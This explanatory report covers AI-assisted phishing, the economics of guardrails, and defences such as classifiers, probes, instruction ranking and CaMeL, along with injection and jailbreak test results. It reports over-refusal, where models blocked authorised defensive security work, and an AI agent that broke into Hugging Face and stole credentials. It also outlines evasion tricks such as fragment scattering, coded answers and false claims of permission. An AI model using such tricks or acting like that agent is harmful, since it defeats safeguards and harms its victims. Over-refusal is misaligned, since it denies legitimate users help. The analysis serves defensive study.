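Suppose a detector flags 50% of emails, catching 80% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the human-written ones. The true share of machine-written emails is then about 62%, because the detector misses more machine-written emails than it wrongly flags human-written ones. The researchers used their most precise detector and described their figures as minimum estimates for this reason.

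But the false positive rate was measured on emails written in 2022 or earlier. If people now write more like chatbots, or run drafts through a grammar checker, the detector may flag more human emails than before. Raising e to 10% in the example would lower the estimate only from 62% to 57%. With 14% of emails flagged, as for business email compromise, the same change would lower it from about 16% to 6%. The finding that models write a large share of spam is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure for targeted fraud.

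Detectors can also miss machine-written emails if the spammer uses an unfamiliar model or edits the text. The sample contained only emails that Barracuda had caught, so if models help spam get past filters, the machine-written share of the emails that reached people could be higher.

A spammer who has a model correct a draft may count the same as one who has a model write everything. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce typing and grammar mistakes, without changing their strategies. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) also reports A/B testing, in which a sender tries several wordings to see which works best. Correcting or rewording a spam email rarely requires a jailbreak, so the 51% figure does not measure how often guardrails fail.

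### The effect on breaches

If models made phishing much more effective, phishing should account for a larger share of break-ins at organisations. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, compares its records of breaches with data from Anthropic on 793 banned Claude users. The period these data cover largely overlaps with that of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied.

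Of the techniques these users worked on with Claude for getting into a network, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% exploited software flaws. Yet the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may improve the English in weaker groups' emails without making the emails more successful.

The flat share is useful evidence, but a share can stay level while the number of attacks rises, and better filters could have offset better emails. Exploited flaws have also grown quickly, starting 31% of breaches and overtaking stolen credentials as the most common way in, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Verizon doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where many phishing emails and romance scams do harm. The reported doubling of machine-written text in malicious emails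 comes from the previous year's report, though some press coverage gives the impression that it happened in 2026.

Surveys of victims are more alarming. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* reports that more than a quarter of organisations worldwide, and 22% in Britain, had experienced AI-generated attacks. The title presents the British figure as a share of breaches, but the text gives it as a share of organisations. Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks and phishing 17%. Victims may notice a fake voice or face afterwards, but they usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote an email, so the phishing figure is little better than a guess.

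### Would attackers simply switch models?

Some people argue that guardrails on hosted models are a minor obstacle because open-weight models are free, private and impossible to recall. Others reply that attackers still prefer hosted models, so refusals and bans raise their costs. Both positions can be stated in terms of what an attacker gains. Let H be the value of the work an attacker can do with a hosted model, g the cost of getting past its guardrails, and O the value of the work with the best unguarded alternative, after its running costs. The attacker stays with the hosted model as long as

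H − g > O

Once g exceeds H − O, the attacker switches to an open-weight model, so even perfect guardrails can cost the attacker at most H − O. For example, suppose a criminal could earn $1,000 a month with a hosted model. Perfect guardrails would cost the criminal $50 a month if an open-weight model would bring in $950, and $700 if it would bring in $300.

For phishing emails, the gap between open-weight models and better ones is probably small, so the argument for substitution is strong. Open-weight models readily wrote usable phishing emails in the GuardPhish tests, and they also wrote the personalised emails in Czybik and colleagues' trial. A better model might have done better, but an email needs only a few good paragraphs.

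The case for using an open-weight model is weaker for long programming jobs, where a model has to keep track of many files and repair its own mistakes. Four in five of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Anthropic's programming agent, and the attackers in the Talos logs also mostly used closed models. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members adopted Claude widely for programming from January 2026. These people could have downloaded a free model, but many instead risked bans, paid resellers or used stolen accounts.

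Anthropic can't count the attackers who chose open-weight models from its own records, because those attackers don't appear in them, and any other company that hosts models has the same problem. Forum discussions are better evidence because they include people who use either kind of model. Complaints there about offline models suggest that H − O was still substantial for ordinary members in 2026. It may be much smaller for a group that can afford the hardware for the largest open-weight models, and it will shrink for everyone if those models improve faster than hosted ones.

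When a model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker's best alternative may be tools that predate ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues found that ready-made scripts still dominated the market for hacking tools, and that novices got more from them than from chatbots. Half of the techniques that the banned users in Verizon's figures worked on already appeared in at least 55 known pieces of malicious or security-testing software, and fewer than 2.5% were rare.

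Much of the criminal use that Hughes and colleagues observed would not have triggered a guardrail. Forum members used models to fill websites with articles that attract advertising money, to write e-books and to fix ordinary code. Neither better refusals nor restrictions on open-weight models would do much to prevent this.

Hughes and colleagues propose measuring the effect of guardrails, where they apply, by tracking what criminals charge for prohibited content. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman, or $8 for ten. Such sales suggest that many buyers could not easily make the pictures themselves. A falling price would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that commercial guardrails had weakened or that open-weight image generators had become easier to use.

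## Tests of defences and what they cost legitimate users

Model companies can pay people to try to break a guardrail, which measures its strength more directly than tracking black-market prices does. A good test also measures how many legitimate requests the guardrail blocks and how much computing it uses. A filter that blocked every request would stop every attack but make the product unusable.

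### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built safety classifiers from a list of plain-language rules called a constitution. The rules permitted explanations of school chemistry, for example, and restricted help with purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers varied these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the user's input, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway, even if an attacker has got the model past its opening refusal.

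Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the guardrails on nearly every question in a subject. It offered up to $15,000 and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One seemed to have succeeded, but Anthropic found that a software fault had released up to 128 tokens after a classifier flagged the answer.

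This prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them automatically on jailbreaks held back from training. The guarded model refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The thousands of hours of human attacks were therefore a test of the stricter prototype, not of the system with the low refusal rate.

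Further testing exposed two weaknesses, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering fragments of it through a longer harmless text. They could also have the model answer in coded language that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the question. Such tricks can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. By Nikolić and colleagues' formula, those drops are jailbreak taxes of 34% and 56%.

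The new classifier reads the question and answer together, which increased the computation needed to run the system by half. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of it. The probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that monitors every exchange while the model writes. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

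In the table below, a high-risk attack is one that got substantial detail on more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
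| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because it depends on very few high-risk attacks. Attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If the final system were no better than the older one, attackers would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

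Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when they retested the older system, its rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak that drew as much detail from the two-classifier version as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

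All these results concern weapons. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can identify them from their content alone. A fake bank notice may be identical to a real one, so a classifier's success against weapons questions is not evidence that it would do as well against phishing.

### Filters sold to businesses

A business that builds on someone else's model can usually switch on the hosting company's own filters. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by the security team Unit 42, compared these filters on three large, unnamed cloud platforms in tests completed before 10 March 2025. All three platforms ran the same underlying model, with every filter at its strictest level. The tests used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had each worked on some model before.

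The three platforms' input filters blocked 65, 112 and 114 of the jailbreaks, and one, six and 131 of the harmless prompts. The 131 included 95 maths questions and 25 requests to review ordinary code. All three platforms blocked at least one harmless request for a code review, perhaps because code resembles the material in a cyberattack.

When Unit 42 tested the three output filters alone, they caught only two, one and none of the harmful answers. The counts were low partly because the model often refused by itself and left the filter nothing to block, but some harmful answers got past both. A business that adds an output filter to a model weakly trained to refuse may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

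### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

Even a good classifier can block mostly innocent requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 4,995 innocent ones, so 84% of the blocked requests are innocent.

In general, if a share m of requests is malicious, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly blocks a share w of the others, the innocent share of blocked requests is

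(1 − m) × w / ((1 − m) × w + m × c)

The next table applies Unit 42's results for input filters to the same million requests. The numbers are only illustrative, because real traffic contains a different mix of subjects and the rate for Platform 1 comes from a single blocked prompt.

| Filter | Malicious requests stopped | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
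| The example above | 950 | 4,995 | 84% |
| Platform 1 | 528 | 999 | 65% |
| Platform 2 | 911 | 5,994 | 87% |
| Platform 3 | 927 | 130,869 | 99% |

Moving from Platform 2 to Platform 3 would stop about 16 more malicious requests and block nearly 125,000 more innocent ones. The estimate of 16 is doubtful because the two platforms' results differed by only two jailbreaks in the test.

A filter can be worth using even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. Blocking five harmless chemistry questions may be justified if it stops one attempt to make a nerve agent. Blocking five payment reminders to stop one scam letter probably isn't, since the scammer can write the letter another way. A high share of harmless requests does limit how a company can respond to a block, because closing every account that triggered the filter once would mostly ban people who had done nothing wrong.

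The calculation also shows why companies apply stricter filters to some accounts than to others. If one request in a hundred were malicious instead of one in a thousand, the same classifier would block 9,500 malicious requests and 4,950 innocent ones, and the innocent share of blocked requests would fall to 34%. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it assesses as higher risk. This works only if the company assesses accounts well, which is hard to do for new accounts because they have little history.

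### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, and then text from web pages, files and tools, which the model should treat as information rather than instructions. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking one.

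The training can make a model too cautious, as it did when Zverev and colleagues' models began to ignore instructions they should have followed. Ranking also depends on the developer having written a relevant rule. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with using the model through the developer interface with no system prompt. Companies that use the developer interface don't get that protection unless they write similar instructions.

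OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a way to find more of the conflicts that a model handles badly. OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play, in which the attacker improves by practising against models that are learning to resist it, and then used its attacks to make other models more robust. OpenAI built the attacker partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. Such tests can no longer show whether a new model is safer than the last, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who studies a particular defence and adapts. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences they tested.

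### Withholding only the harmful part

A refusal doesn't help an honest user, so some models are trained to answer the safe part of a request. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in 2025. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can instead of either complying fully or refusing. If someone who says they train office staff asks for a phishing email, such a model might explain the warning signs and suggest how to run the exercise without writing a ready-to-send message.

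An honest trainer loses less this way than through a flat refusal, but still doesn't get the email. The approach also doesn't depend on whether the trainer is telling the truth. However, an attacker can collect safe parts from several conversations and combine them, as Glukhov and colleagues described.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a different compromise, in which an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered when Fable 5's safeguards were triggered. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. At launch in June 2026, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That limit is a hundred times Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05%, but the two are not directly comparable, because the Fable 5 figure counts sessions, which may contain many requests, and covers more subjects than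 weapons. Switching to a weaker model also inconveniences users less than a refusal would, because its answer is usually better than none.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Engineers can also design the software so that hidden text cannot affect what an assistant does. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues published in 2025, one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from the emails or web pages. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks the developer's rules before it sends or changes anything.

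Suppose a clerk asks such an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and save it in a folder. The first model writes the steps as a program before the assistant reads any email. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the clerk's other emails, it has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that reads the invoice can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

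The design requires a developer to write rules for what information may go where. The assistant also handles some jobs badly, such as "Do whatever this email asks", because it can't plan them before reading the documents. If the rules are too strict, the user has to approve so many steps that they may stop reading the requests.

Like other limits on what an assistant can do, CaMeL offers less protection against false text. The second model has to read every email to summarise an inbox, so hidden text can still add a false task to the summary. The software could label the task with the email it came from so that the clerk could check it.

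### Scores for current models

Companies now publish test results for prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Some of the figures below come from press accounts of those cards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 under direct attack come from Conley and Chang's tests, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). VentureBeat gives the figures for injection through a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen, and The Decoder gives those for Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores, which the table shows as failure rates (100% minus the score).

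| Model | Test | Attack success or failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Direct, single prompts, no outside filters | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Direct, in conversation, no outside filters | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
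| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, 15 attempts, test by the firm Gray Swan | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | 8.5% |

The companies can't be ranked from these rows, because each test used different attacks. Comparisons within one test are more useful. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have improved during 2026, at least against the attacks their makers chose.

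The results for Opus 4.6, released in February, are out of date as a guide to Claude but still show how much the setting matters. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, external safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded within 200 attempts. The figures also fit Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that some targets are much harder than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 98% of the time within 20 attempts, but they succeeded only 78.6% of the time within 200.

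No attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is impressive, but it can't establish that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of attacks, the result would be consistent at the 95% level with a true rate as high as 2.3%. The scenarios were not a random sample, and criminals will try attacks that the test didn't include.

A small failure rate can also matter when an attacker sends the same email to many people. In the earlier example of hidden text in a supplier's email, the assistant followed the instruction 40% of the time and the attack worked on 2% of recipients. If the assistant followed it only 2.87% of the time, GPT-6 Sol's failure rate in OpenAI's tests, the number of victims among 10,000 recipients would fall from 200 to about 14. That is a large improvement, but 14 victims may still be enough for a fraudster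 who needs one big payment. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's test attacks are about as hard to resist as one false line in a summary.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security work more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations. Anthropic compensates with classifiers outside the model, which it has set to a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it works on their false positives. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more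 legitimate ones.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its test as the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, presents this as a strength of its benchmark. If the claim is right, it also reflects well on Gemini, since the attacks in every other known benchmark had failed.

Companies also judge for themselves whether a reported jailbreak counts. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, since Souly and colleagues found that many apparent jailbreaks produce nothing useful, but outsiders can't easily check without the full outputs.

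### How long experts need

The time an expert needs to break a guardrail can be more informative than a success rate, because it better reflects the effort an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers ran the fraud tests described earlier, measured this time for jailbreaks that seek help with biological weapons. It found that its experts needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for one model, up from minutes for a model released months earlier, though they still found one for every system they tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025).

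Cunningham and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. Participants found four universal jailbreaks on the older classifiers, taking an average of 27 hours per jailbreak. They found only one on the classifier that reads question and answer together, and it took 100 hours. On the final system, they found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours and did not work on all the questions. With so few discoveries, the times depend heavily on who happened to take part.

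Several hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a novice but a minor one for a government. The effort is easier to justify if the attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for thousands of requests over several months, and may not be worthwhile if the company blocks it after a few days. These measurements concern the best-protected subjects, so they do not imply that a phishing email takes hours to obtain.

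### The cost to defenders

Over-refusal especially hinders people who investigate attacks, because their work contains the same code and commands as the attacks. In Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real examples and found that models refuse authorised defensive tasks when the wording resembles an attack. The examples came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend computer networks. The tasks were therefore real defensive work, although a student competition differs from a company's response to a break-in.

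In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to do this kind of work on its own systems. An autonomous AI agent had entered through a malicious dataset, stolen login credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

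Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The attacker was software that OpenAI was testing. Fortune reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that arises when guardrails built to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work. When a model refuses a request, the analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps during an attack. Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions or remove the safety training from one.

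The argument is sound for defenders who depend on a single hosted model, but Talos overstates it in two places. First, it writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Changing models must have taken some time, but Hugging Face's own account mentions no delay and reports that the models did in hours what would usually take days. Second, refusals also hinder attackers who use hosted models. Most attackers in Talos's own log study used such models, and refusals slowed several of them considerably.

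The reasoning about attackers who switch models also applies to defenders. A defender whose request is refused loses at most the difference in capability between the hosted model and the best alternative, plus the time and money needed to switch. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, the main difficulty is having the alternative ready, which is easy for a company whose business is hosting models but hard for a hospital with two security staff.

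Talos recommends that organisations record how often their models refuse and arrange a fallback. They can run a model themselves, rent computing from a company that adds no filters, or automatically send refused requests to a second model. Talos also suggests that companies in an industry could share an unrestricted model. An organisation may wait months for the hardware to run its own model, and a shared model could be overloaded when an incident hits the whole industry. An unrestricted model is also more useful to an intruder, a risk Talos doesn't include in its list of drawbacks.

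Hugging Face gives similar advice about preparing a model in advance, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It shared its feedback with the providers.

### Verifying who is asking

Developers mainly address the safety penalty by giving verified users fewer restrictions. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now block prohibited activity such as ransomware development in real time, while its Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue riskier dual-use work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An article on daily.dev argues for more authorisation of this kind and calls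 OpenAI's trusted access programme a step in the right direction.

Verification gives defenders a separate service where a larger share of users are legitimate. If most defenders move there, a company can filter its public service more strictly while turning fewer of them away. But organisations have to apply in advance, because they may not have time to prove their identity during a break-in. Anthropic's invitation is also addressed to organisations, so it may not help the lone researcher Talos found working honestly within a bounty programme. Verification also makes accounts more valuable to criminals, who already steal ordinary ones.

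Identity checks counter false pretexts by relying on evidence from outside the conversation instead of the user's story. Most of the other defences were built for different problems. Ranking instructions and separating untrusted text protect against instructions hidden by an outsider, but not against a user who lies. Ranking helps against a lie only if the developer has written a rule that the lie contradicts, such as a homework tutor's rule against giving anyone full solutions. Classifiers that read the question and answer together are good at spotting ciphers and scattered fragments, but the attackers Talos observed mostly claimed in plain language to have permission, so there was nothing to decode.

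Some models now ask about a user's purpose earlier. Anthropic noted this as an improvement in Sonnet 5, which may ask before it starts the task. The question may deter a casual user, and an honest answer can clear up a misunderstanding. But the bulk mailer in the Talos logs answered every objection until the model accepted an answer.

A guardrail can also defeat a pretext by ignoring it, which works for content that few honest users need, such as ransomware. Account histories are another source of evidence. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk and has improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations. Using that context should make task splitting harder.

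None of these measures is easy to apply to ordinary deceptive writing. The verification programmes cover security and biomedical work. A small shop that wants to remind a customer about an unpaid bill is unlikely to submit documents first, and an AI company that required them would probably lose the shop's business to a competitor that did not.
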